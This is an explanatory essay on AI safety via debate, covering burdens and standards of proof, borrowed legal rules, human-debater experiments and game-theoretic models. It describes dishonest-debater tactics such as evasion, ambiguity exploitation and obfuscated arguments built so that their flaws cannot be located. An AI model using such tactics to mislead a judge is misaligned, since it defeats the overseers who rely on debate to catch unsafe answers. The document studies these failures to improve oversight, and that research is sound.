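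An internal critique naturally supports a weak denial, because it explains why the proposer's case is likely to fail without showing that the update is unsafe. An external critique can support a strong denial if it reveals a serious enough failure.

A critic may make a strong denial and then retreat to a weak one when the proposer asks for proof. The judge can prevent this by making the critic choose one at the start. The supervisor then also knows how much a win for the critic proves.

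A critic who challenges a claim without arguing against it may still need a reason for the challenge. Macagno, in a commentary on van Laar's *Criticism in need of clarification*, says that criticizing a position presupposes some reason for not accepting it, which the critic can state and defend. This is a reasonable assumption in ordinary conversation, because people seldom ask "why?" about things they have no reason to doubt. But a critic trained to win will ask whenever asking helps it win, even if it has no reason to doubt the claim.

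One remedy is to make the critic say what evidence would satisfy it. Krabbe and van Laar quote a scene from Plato's *Euthydemus* in which two men claim to know everything. Ctesippus asks each of them how many teeth the other has, and offers to believe the rest of their claims if a count proves them right. They therefore know exactly what evidence to produce. His offer is too generous, since a man could know about teeth and little else, but a critic could name the evidence it wants without promising to concede the whole debate. If it then rejected that evidence, the judge would have good reason to discount its doubts.

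### How sure the judge has to be

The side with the burden of persuasion also needs to know the standard of proof, which is how convincing its case must be. One way to set this standard is to compare the harm of wrongly accepting a claim with the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, traces this approach to a 1968 paper by John Kaplan about when juries should convict.

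Let *p* be the probability that the update is safe. Let *A* be the cost of accepting an unsafe update and *R* the cost of rejecting a safe one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the update has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, because it does harm only if the update is unsafe. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *pR*. The judge should accept when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pR*, which means when

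*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If a wrong acceptance carries a loss of 9 and a wrong rejection a loss of 1, the standard is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. When the probability that the update is safe is 0.8, accepting it has an expected loss of 1.8 and rejecting it 0.8, so the judge should reject it even though it is probably safe. At 0.95, the expected losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so the judge should accept it. If both mistakes carry the same loss, the standard is 0.5, which is roughly the "balance of probabilities" that civil courts use.

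A judge that can estimate *p* doesn't need a separate default verdict, because every probability falls on one side of the threshold or the other. Estimating *p* is the hard part, and the estimate depends partly on what the judge believed before the debate. Koppl calculates how strong the evidence in a trial must be for jurors with different starting beliefs, measuring strength by how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if not. If jurors must be 90% sure of guilt to convict, those who start at 50% need evidence with a strength of 9, and those who start at 10% need 81. Jurors who start above 90% would convict even if the evidence pointed slightly towards innocence.

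The same arithmetic applies to AI debate. If a judge is right to begin 95% sure that the update is safe, it should still accept the update after hearing evidence that is twice as likely if the update is unsafe. But if the 95% comes from the proposer's record on routine updates, it may be a poor guide to an unusual one. A proposer with a good record could then get a bad update accepted even though the critic had found real evidence against it.

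Koppl also warns that changing a standard of proof changes what people do. He feared that Larry Laudan's proposal to make it easier to convict people with serious criminal records would leave police more inclined to blame them for unsolved crimes. Similarly, if a judge starts accepting weaker proof, training will reward proposers for offering it. More of their answers may then be wrong, and a judge relying on their earlier record will overestimate *p*. A standard of 0.9 also doesn't guarantee nine wrong rejections for each wrong acceptance, because that ratio also depends on how many of the updates are safe and how well the judge can tell safe updates from unsafe ones.

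Debaters should know the standard beforehand, whatever it is. Treating a claim as false because nobody proved it is normally a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) recounts the view that this form of argument can be legitimate in trials, because their standards are precise and everyone learns them in advance.

### Reasons for an uneven burden

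It isn't obvious that one side should have a heavier burden. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that when people are trying to find the truth, everyone should normally have to support what they claim. They blame an uneven burden for doctors' slowness to accept that bacteria can cause stomach ulcers. Two Australian researchers began reporting the link in 1983, but doctors treated the older theory, which blamed stomach acid, as the default. The US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. A presumption in favor of what the judge already believes would be similarly harmful in AI debate, which is supposed to help when the judge's beliefs may be wrong.

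Dare and Kingsbury make an exception for safety. If a homeowner offers a handyman a ladder, the homeowner should have to show that it is safe, because an uncleaned gutter matters much less than a fall. They acknowledge that the ulcer case was partly a safety question too, since the existing treatment worked fairly well and antibiotics had side effects. The software update is clearly a safety question, like the ladder. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies the same idea to a whole AI system by outlining how a developer could argue that the system is safe in a particular setting. The developer has its own burden of proof, and winning debates can supply only part of its argument.

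Courts also shift burdens for reasons other than safety. Hay, in *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997), works out four conditions that favor moving the burden from the plaintiff, who brings the case, to the defendant:

- The plaintiff is probably right, given what the court already knows. If a driver ran a red light, some courts presume that the driver was negligent.
- The plaintiff would find it more expensive to present the evidence. Someone who stores another person's goods may have to explain how they came to be damaged, since the owner wasn't there.
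- The plaintiff has more at stake.
- A mistake against the plaintiff would do more harm to society.

The second condition is most compelling when one side would otherwise have to prove something it can't, which lawyers call *probatio diabolica*, or the devil's proof. Suppose a company patents a manufacturing process and a rival starts selling the same product. The company can't see inside the rival's factory, so it can't prove which process the rival used. A court could presume that the rival used the patented process unless the rival shows otherwise, or order the rival to hand over its records.

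Both remedies would work in AI debate. If only the proposer can see its test logs, the judge could require it to prove that the payment tests ran, or give the critic the logs. Sharing the logs is usually better because it gives the judge more evidence, while reversing the burden only changes who loses when that evidence is missing. The proposer can also face an impossible demand, such as proving that a large program has no faults. It can instead show that the program passes an agreed set of tests, and the critic should then have to point to any fault those tests don't cover.

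The party with better access to the evidence shouldn't always have the burden of proof. Dare and Kingsbury compare tax returns with used cars. Taxpayers usually have to prove their income because they keep the records. The seller of a used car knows more about it than the buyer, but the law often leaves the buyer to discover its faults because the buyer wants to find them. In AI debate, the proposer is like the seller and the critic is like the buyer. Relying on the critic to find faults makes sense only if it can inspect the update properly, and if it can't, the proposer should have to show its records, as a taxpayer does.

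### When both debaters know more than the judge

Hay's model closely resembles AI debate. Both parties can obtain the evidence, and the court sees it only if one of them presents it. Hay first assumes that both parties know what the evidence shows and that presenting it costs less than winning is worth. The court then reaches the right verdict whichever party has the burden of proof.

Suppose both debaters have read the complete test log, which shows whether the update is safe, and either can show it to the judge. The debater with the burden of proof will show the log and win if it supports their side, and will lose if it doesn't. The proposer therefore wins when the update is safe and the critic wins when it isn't, whoever has the burden. The burden only changes how much the judge has to read. If 80 of every 100 updates are safe, the judge will read 80 logs when the proposer has the burden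 and 20 when the critic has it.

Hay adds that a plaintiff who is sure of losing won't sue, which is a reason to trust the claims that do reach court. AI debate has no such filter, because a critic that gains by winning and loses nothing when an objection fails will object to everything. The judge therefore learns nothing from the fact that it objected.

The result also fails when the parties are unsure what the evidence shows. In Hay's model, a party with the burden presents evidence only if its estimated chance of winning times what it stands to gain exceeds the cost of presenting the evidence. A party that is right may therefore present nothing and lose. The expected cost of such mistakes is the probability that the party with the burden is right, times the probability that it fails to present its evidence, times the cost of wrongly deciding against it.

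Suppose again that 80% of updates are safe, and that the loss is 9 for a wrong acceptance and 1 for a wrong rejection. Suppose also that a proposer with a safe update fails to present its proof a quarter of the time, perhaps because the proof exceeds the word limit, and that a critic misses half of unsafe updates. The expected loss per debate is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.2 if the proposer has the burden and 0.2 × 0.5 × 9 = 0.9 if the critic has it. The proposer should therefore have the burden even though it is usually right. The burden should move to the critic only if the critic missed fewer than one unsafe update in nine, which would be harder with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws the critic cannot locate.

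A judge can also learn from what a debater leaves out. If the judge knows that the proposer has the log and could easily show it, the proposer's failure to show it suggests that the log is bad. The inference is much weaker if the proposer might never have had the log. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) models an arbitrator who depends on two interested parties and can't verify how much they know, and works out how the arbitrator's rule should change with the quality of their information. The designer of an AI debate has an advantage over this arbitrator, because the designer can give both debaters the same files and tell the judge which ones they received.

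Some of the usual reasons for shifting a burden therefore apply to AI debate better than others. If both debaters have the same evidence, access to evidence is no reason to put the burden on either one, though one may still need far more space to present its case. The judge's sense of which side is probably right is a weak guide when the questions were chosen because the judge can't answer them. The harm each kind of error would do is a better basis, since the supervisor can estimate it without knowing whether the answer is correct.

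### Borrowing rules from courts and debating competitions

Besides the burden of proof, AI debate could borrow legal rules about which evidence to allow. In *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, Cullen O'Keefe points out that trials, like AI debates, involve high stakes and leave the final decision about the facts to people. US federal courts generally admit evidence that makes a relevant fact more or less probable, but there are many exceptions. Under Rule 403, for example, a court may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Other rules restrict the use of past convictions to discredit a witness. O'Keefe suggests training AI debaters to avoid the kinds of arguments that courts exclude, or having a mediator remove them before the judge reads the debate.

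A rule like the one about past convictions could apply to consistency attacks. A judge might let the critic show that the proposer contradicted itself about the payment tests, but bar it from listing the proposer's contradictions in unrelated debates. Whether this would help depends on how much those unrelated contradictions reveal about the proposer's reliability and how much the judge would overreact to them.

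A mediator is harder to carry over from law to AI debate. In a jury trial, a trained judge decides which evidence jurors with no legal training may see. A mediator in AI debate would have to recognize misleading arguments from systems that may be more capable than any available supervisor. It could still enforce simple rules, such as removing quotations that don't match their source.

Some also doubt that evidence law is designed to find the truth. When a commenter raised this on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, O'Keefe replied that most of the rules are, with a few exceptions such as lawyer-client confidentiality. He added that the criminal standard of proof instead reflects a preference for punishing too little over punishing too much. Dare and Kingsbury are more skeptical. They cite a New Zealand court that dismissed a marijuana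 possession charge because the police had found the drug in an illegal search. They also note that some lawyers are famous for discrediting truthful witnesses. These examples don't show that trials usually go wrong, but they are a good reason to test a courtroom rule before assuming that it helps honest debaters.

Competitive debate is a worse model in one important respect, because the adjudicator can't penalize even a plain factual error unless the other team mentions it. Dare and Kingsbury quote a debating society's guideline that "An argument, however weak, stands until it is rebutted". That rule makes sense for comparing two teams' skills, but an AI judge that knows a claim is false should be free to use that knowledge.

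*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) proposes borrowing the structure of American policy debate. Its author had seen research in which critics held back their best objection until the last turn. In policy debate, two teams first set out their arguments in speeches, with cross-examination in between. They then give shorter rebuttals, with no new arguments allowed. The affirmative team has the burden of proof and, in return, gets the last speech.

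Two former competitive debaters replied that human debate is more useful as a warning. David Africa described debaters who talk too fast or misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it, and he reported seeing something similar in AI experiments. Ethan Elasky, who now researches AI debate, objected that policy debaters must state their whole case in their opening speeches, which AI debaters can't do when the tree of possible arguments is too large to write out. A ban on new arguments after the opening would stop them from exploring that tree.

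Elasky suggested other ways to stop critics from holding back objections. In debates that explore a large argument, a debater could give up some of its reward in exchange for another round to answer a late objection. In shorter debates, each side could set out its full case at the start and then add only direct responses to new points. This second rule resembles the Dutch requirement to raise claims at the first opportunity, and the judge would have to decide whether the critic could have objected earlier.

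## Experiments with human debaters

A rule that works in a courtroom may still fail when an AI system is trying to win with a wrong answer. One way to test this is to have people play the AI systems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI did this in the second half of 2019. It compares the problem to hiring a physicist and paying for answers that look good to a layperson, which would reward lazy and wrong answers. If no rules can get honest answers from a human expert in that position, it will probably be hard to get them from an AI system that knows more physics than anyone.

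### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

Each debate had two debaters who understood physics and a judge who knew much less. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same, because the floating cube already displaces its own weight in water.) The team wanted questions that careful judges often got wrong but debaters could reliably answer. They avoided questions such as one about slinkies, where videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could explain why.

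At first, the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to online workers and measure whether debate made them more accurate. The workers rushed, but debates also failed to work reliably with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then stopped looking for a small statistical improvement and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. In theory, honest debaters have a systematic advantage, so they should nearly always win, and the team could quickly notice when they didn't. Whenever the debates failed, the team looked for the cause and changed the rules.

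### Pinning down an evasive debater

Dishonest debaters often escaped refutation by avoiding definite statements. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater dodged the question by pretending not to understand what "density varying" meant and asking one of their own. Other debaters ignored questions or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments, and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. If a debater never says anything definite, the opponent has no claim to attack, so neither an internal nor an external critique can succeed.

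A more attentive judge wouldn't solve this problem. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes imagined a judge listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The judge can't tell which alleged mistake to look into, but the physicists can, so the rules should use their knowledge to steer the debate towards the real one.

The team therefore divided debates into rounds with a fixed structure:

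1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four claims in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections they received. If they concede one, it becomes part of their own argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.

The debate ends when no challenged objections are left or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The judge then decides who won the last round, which should be about one small claim, and that debater wins the whole debate.

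Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and supports this by claiming that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that only four are, and the next round is about that objection. The round after that is about whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10. A judge who couldn't list the primes up to 20 can probably answer that question.

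If a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection, the rules also required judges to assume that they would probably have accepted each objection after hearing it argued, and that nobody had left out an obvious one. The team was fairly sure that this was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by making any objection with a better chance than that, however weak. The honest debater should challenge it only if doing so offers a better chance of winning than conceding does. An honest debater who is far ahead may therefore concede a bad objection to avoid risking the whole debate on it, and a judge who treats the concession as proof will come to believe something false.

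### Why honest debaters needed a case of their own

Barnes and colleagues also noticed that debaters gained an advantage by controlling how the judge thought about the problem. A dishonest debater could break the problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they had to attack an argument like this than when they made a constructive argument that the dishonest debater had to attack. The team gave no figures for this difference. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had separately worried about imbalances between attack and defense, which are well known in competitive policy debate.

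In response, the team made the format symmetric. Both debaters wrote at the same time, and each made a positive case and attacked the other's. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) describes a further change, which added to each round the question of which answer was better given everything said in that round. An honest debater could use this question to attack a misleading conclusion even when every claim behind it was true.

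This experience suggests a risk in proposer-critic debate, where the critic has no answer of its own to defend. If the proposer in the software debate chooses tests that leave out payments, and they all pass, a critic who can only dispute individual results will find nothing false. The critic needs to be able to argue that the proposer chose the wrong tests, and to present its own account of what a safe update requires.

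### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Once debates focused on single claims, dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguity. Debaters can't define unfamiliar concepts precisely in 250 characters, and the judge can't punish every ambiguous statement because honest debaters make them too.

One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is under water. But the air bubble also took up space under water, so the total displacement doesn't increase and nothing spills. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase.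 Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made that step true. The honest debater could try to explain the trick to the judge, but this didn't work reliably.

Barnes told Filan that one early idea was to make debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless because nobody can list an answer to every question an opponent might ask. The team instead used cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't tell which meaning of an ambiguous term would help it later. For example, the honest debater can ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air.

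- **The copies say that it means only the ice.** The honest debater attacks the inference, because the ice can displace more water without the total increasing.
- **The copies say that it includes the air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more, because the air doesn't sink but escapes.
- **The copies disagree.** The honest debater shows the judge two conflicting answers.
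- **The copies refuse to answer.** The honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the refusal to show that the opponent is being evasive.

If the copies agree, the honest debater still has to show that one step of the argument is false, but cross-examination prevents the opponent from changing what that step means. If the copies disagree, the contradiction is itself evidence that the argument works only if the same words mean different things in different places.

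The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it doesn't use up the judge's time. Debaters could ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This makes it easy to expose a dishonest debater whose copies answer at random, but it could also hurt an honest debater who occasionally slips. If each copy of an honest debater has a 5% chance of giving a wrong answer, the chance that at least one of ten copies does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Showing the judge all ten answers would make such a slip much less damaging. A commenter on *Writeup* similarly worried that a debater could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that even honest copies would answer it differently.

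Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers needed substitutes for copies. In one version, a debater who was surprised by an opponent's answer could return to the round where the disputed statement first appeared. The opponent then committed to an answer, and they replayed the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another version, each debater has a teammate who leaves the room, later sees only the early part of the debate, and answers the same question. The other team wins if it can tell which answer came from the teammate. The researchers had not yet tried this version when they published *Writeup*.

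Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, and they had a proof that in theory it widens the range of problems debate can solve. They did not compare matched debates with and without it, so the evidence that it helps human judges consists of a handful of promising cases.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest and would not mislead them. A judge who finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied should therefore rule against that debater. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can treat it as true. Barnes and colleagues thought judges would find it much easier to look for a lie than to weigh the overall strength of two arguments.

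The assumption that one of the two debaters is perfectly honest lets a judge decide a debate from a contradiction. In the software debate, the proposer's contradiction about the payment tests doesn't by itself show whether the update is safe. But it does show that the proposer said something false, so the perfectly honest debater must be the critic, who says the update is unsafe. The judge can reach this verdict without finding out whether the payment tests ran.

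The reasoning depends on the assumption, which the team knew would sometimes be false. They defended it as a way to make honesty the best strategy. If the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest opponent more than half of the time, a debater does best by being honest, no matter how the judge would choose between two liars. They worried that during training, while both debaters are still lying, the rule might not reliably reward the one who lies less, and the debaters might never learn to be honest. A commenter replied that the debater who lies more will usually get caught first, which gives some incentive to improve, but that this depends on how much judges reward debaters for correcting mistakes that don't matter.

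Under this assumption, an honest mistake also counts as proof of dishonesty, so a proposer that misspoke would lose even if the update was safe.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Under the team's rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. This default makes sense only if honest debaters can find the flaws that exist. While playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes discovered that they sometimes can't. Barnes believed that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

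Barnes and Christiano later developed a general method for building such obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The sub-claim must help support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The dishonest debater then claims that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer. If the opponent attacks either claim, the dishonest debater defends it in the same way, with another uncertain sub-claim.

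A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let F be the false answer, and let A be a statement that each debater thinks is 50% likely to be true. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim must be false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true under the usual rules of logic. The honest debater therefore knows that there is a mistake but has to guess where it is. To defend "A is true", the dishonest debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and makes two more claims:

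- If B is true, then A is true.
- If the previous claim is true, then A is true.

If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on B. Splitting the other original claim in the same way gives four claims, only one of which is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, only one of them false. An honest debater who had to guess at each split would find the false claim about 0.1% of the time.

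Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a huge number made by multiplying two primes that are extremely hard to find. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says that it does, because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime, and supports the test with a proof. The proof rests on a lemma and on the claim that the lemma makes the test reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which, because anyone who could reliably do so for different values of X could use the answers to find the factors. The false argument therefore survives under the rule that an unrefuted argument stands.

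Suppose the judge adopts the opposite rule and rejects a long argument whenever the opponent insists it contains a flaw somewhere. The dishonest debater can then say that the honest proof contains a mistake that is too hard to find, which is what the honest debater says about the false argument. Obfuscated arguments would fail under this rule, but so would every honest argument too long for the judge to check. The judge can't tell the two kinds apart by checking a few steps, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

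Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA-2048 example would fool anyone. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring an enormous number, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake would be good evidence that the proof is correct. They were more worried about physics, where honest and obfuscated arguments look alike. They believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. When they wrote out honest arguments for comparison, two of the arguments reached about 30 questions each before they were half complete. To side with the honest debater on the smallest questions, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

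Experts don't usually need such long arguments to convince themselves. They may know from practice that one approach to a problem tends to work and another gets messy, but they can't easily prove this to a layperson. A commenter on *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but feared that the honest debater would often have only such intuitions to offer. Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments first. The reply was that this would work only for arguments short enough to write out.

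The evidence for the problem in natural language is informal. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. The researchers had written several of these arguments and judged the flaws hard to find, but they had not robustly shown that dishonest debaters could win this way. Barnes said they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts. To make the testing tougher, Barnes advertised in August 2020 for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play dishonest debaters against trained honest ones. The judges came from an online pool and had five minutes to judge the final round. To qualify, they had to answer all five questions of a reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

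Even without a measured win rate, obfuscated arguments are a serious problem for the rule that an unrefuted argument stands, because the logic version shows that the rule can fail even when the honest debater makes no mistakes. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust a long argument only if debaters could find even a single flaw in it, or if it would remain correct despite a few flaws. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still called the problem an area of active research, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposed a protocol designed to solve it.

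### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

The first clear success with human debaters used questions that a quotation could often help settle. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult reading comprehension questions about science fiction stories, which the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and the researchers assigned these to the debaters at random. The 19 participants, 12 of them members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges.

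The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each statement could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software had checked against the story. After each round, the judge could ask questions, had to give a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. In pilot debates without questions from the judge, the debaters had decided when to stop, and they often stopped too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been.

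The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* was the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* was the number of times the judge continued the debate. Ignoring the length penalty, a judge who was 90% sure of the right answer lost about 0.15 points, while one who was 90% sure of the wrong answer lost about 3.3. Judges therefore did best by reporting their real confidence. In the consultancy condition, the expert defended the wrong answer half the time and had twice as much space.

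Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The comparison also wasn't fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the study and the participants changed over time. The difference remained barely significant after they adjusted for who was judging. When GPT-4 played the experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at arguing for wrong answers, so judges had less need for an opponent to expose it.

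One debate shows how an opponent can help the judge. The question was why a Russian spy in a story sells weapons to two Cuban agents. The honest debater said the spy wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. The dishonest debater said he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling the Cubans that he favored "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge was at first 70% confident in the wrong answer. The honest debater then quoted a later passage, in which the spy leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the dishonest consultant relied on the same remark and never quoted the invoice passage. That judge suspected the consultant was hiding evidence but still chose the wrong answer, with 60% confidence. Michael and colleagues picked this example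 because it showed debate working well, so it doesn't indicate how often debate helps.

The researchers labeled every wrong verdict with one or more causes. The table lists the most relevant causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest expert didn't present important evidence when it was needed | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 38% | 20% |
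| The dishonest expert exploited a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| The honest expert said something false and got exposed | 8% | 4% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

The debates produced only about two dozen wrong verdicts, so 8% means about two of them. Still, the biggest problem in consultancy was hidden evidence, while in debate it was honest debaters who used their evidence badly. Another 8% of the wrong verdicts in debates came from judges who changed their minds and stopped immediately, before anyone could answer their new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in such cases.

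### Lies, mistakes and positive proof

Irving and colleagues originally proposed that a debater caught in a lie should automatically lose. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters can misread a story and judges can't always tell whether a debater has lied. They also wanted to see which norms would develop without it. Judges only had to say how likely it was that the question's author had marked each answer as correct.

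Judges usually turned strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, even though nobody had told them to. This sometimes hurt the honest side. In a debate about the story *Jupiter's Joke*, the honest debater misread where some stolen emeralds were hidden, and the dishonest debater quoted the passage that showed the mistake. The honest debater admitted the error and argued that it didn't affect the answer, but the judge wrote that the debater had been "caught in a flat-out lie" and gave the wrong answer a probability of 90%.

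The dishonest debater's external critique was correct and easy to check, but it had little to do with the question. The dishonest debater won because the judge used the critique to assess the opponent's character. A rule of automatic loss would make every judge do the same. In another debate, a debater with the correct answer deliberately lied because it seemed like the best way to win, and lost. Punishing that lie might encourage honesty in training, but it produced the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues expect strict penalties for lies to become more useful as debaters improve, since strong honest debaters should make fewer mistakes. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael suggested that judges might accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith, under rules that the opponent helps to enforce.

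The researchers also relaxed the rule that an unrefuted argument stands. Judges who weren't convinced by either side could give both answers a probability near 50%. At worst, Michael and colleagues write, judges could decide a debate only when one side had given positive proof of its answer. A judge who did this wouldn't have to accept an obfuscated argument merely because nobody could refute it. But many true answers with long arguments would remain undecided, so debate would help with fewer hard questions. They see this as a cautious starting point. As debaters get better at finding flaws, and judges get better at knowing when debaters can find them, judges could trust unrefuted arguments more.

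Judges may already have done this to some extent. Debaters quoted slightly less of the story per round than consultants did, yet judges were more accurate in debates. Michael and colleagues suspect that claims became more believable when the opponent didn't refute them, so debaters didn't have to back up everything with quotations.

They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. This doesn't contradict the OpenAI team's experience, because that team's physics debaters had to explain unfamiliar concepts without a text to settle the dispute. In the story debates, debaters could quote the story and judges could ask questions. A debate about a software update could resemble either situation, depending on whether a log or a test can answer the question.

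### From human debaters to stronger ones

Small studies like these can reveal flaws in debate rules more easily than they can show that the rules work. If a person can exploit an ambiguous phrase after a few weeks of practice, a more capable AI system probably can too, so even one clear example is a reason to change the rules. But people may fail to exploit a set of rules because they haven't thought of the best dishonest strategy. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because dishonest debaters made mistakes or gave up too easily. Barnes told Filan that failed attempts to break the rules would not be enough, and hoped for more principled arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategy.

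Neither team ran the same debates under different rules for lies or for unrefuted arguments. Their work therefore explains how a rule can go wrong, but doesn't measure whether verdicts are correct more often when a debater caught lying automatically loses than when the judge decides the outcome.

The success with stories may also depend on judges starting without an opinion. In 91% of those debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 human judges, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar developments in science and technology, with no hidden text to quote from. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, going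 from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but judges who flipped a coin would also have improved, to about 50%.

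## Game models: what a contradiction proves and what it should cost

Mathematical models can rule out many dishonest strategies at once, which experiments with people can't. Researchers specify what each debater can say, what the judge can check and how the judge rewards the debaters, and then prove which strategies win. The results depend on the model's assumptions, usually most of all on the assumption that the debaters play perfectly.

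### Counting primes by testing one number

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program and worked out which questions a debate could settle. The judge has to finish in polynomial time, which means that its running time may grow like the square or cube of the question's length, for example, but not exponentially. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The main result is that for every problem in PSPACE, some such judge makes the right answer win if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

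For example, suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes are below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of that range and how many in the upper half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and Bob chooses again. After about 100 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

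By then the judge has tested one number out of roughly 10³⁰ and done some addition. It has not verified any of the ranges Bob did not challenge. The only reason to believe Alice's total is that Bob would have found any false count, followed it down to a single number and won. The result relies on treating a failed refutation as proof. A judge that required positive evidence could not reach a verdict, because it would have only a list of unverified counts.

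More rounds let the judge settle harder questions. A judge working alone can answer only the questions it can compute. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can also answer questions in the class NP, where she supplies a solution and the judge checks it. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that no possible reply can refute. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can answer the questions in PSPACE.

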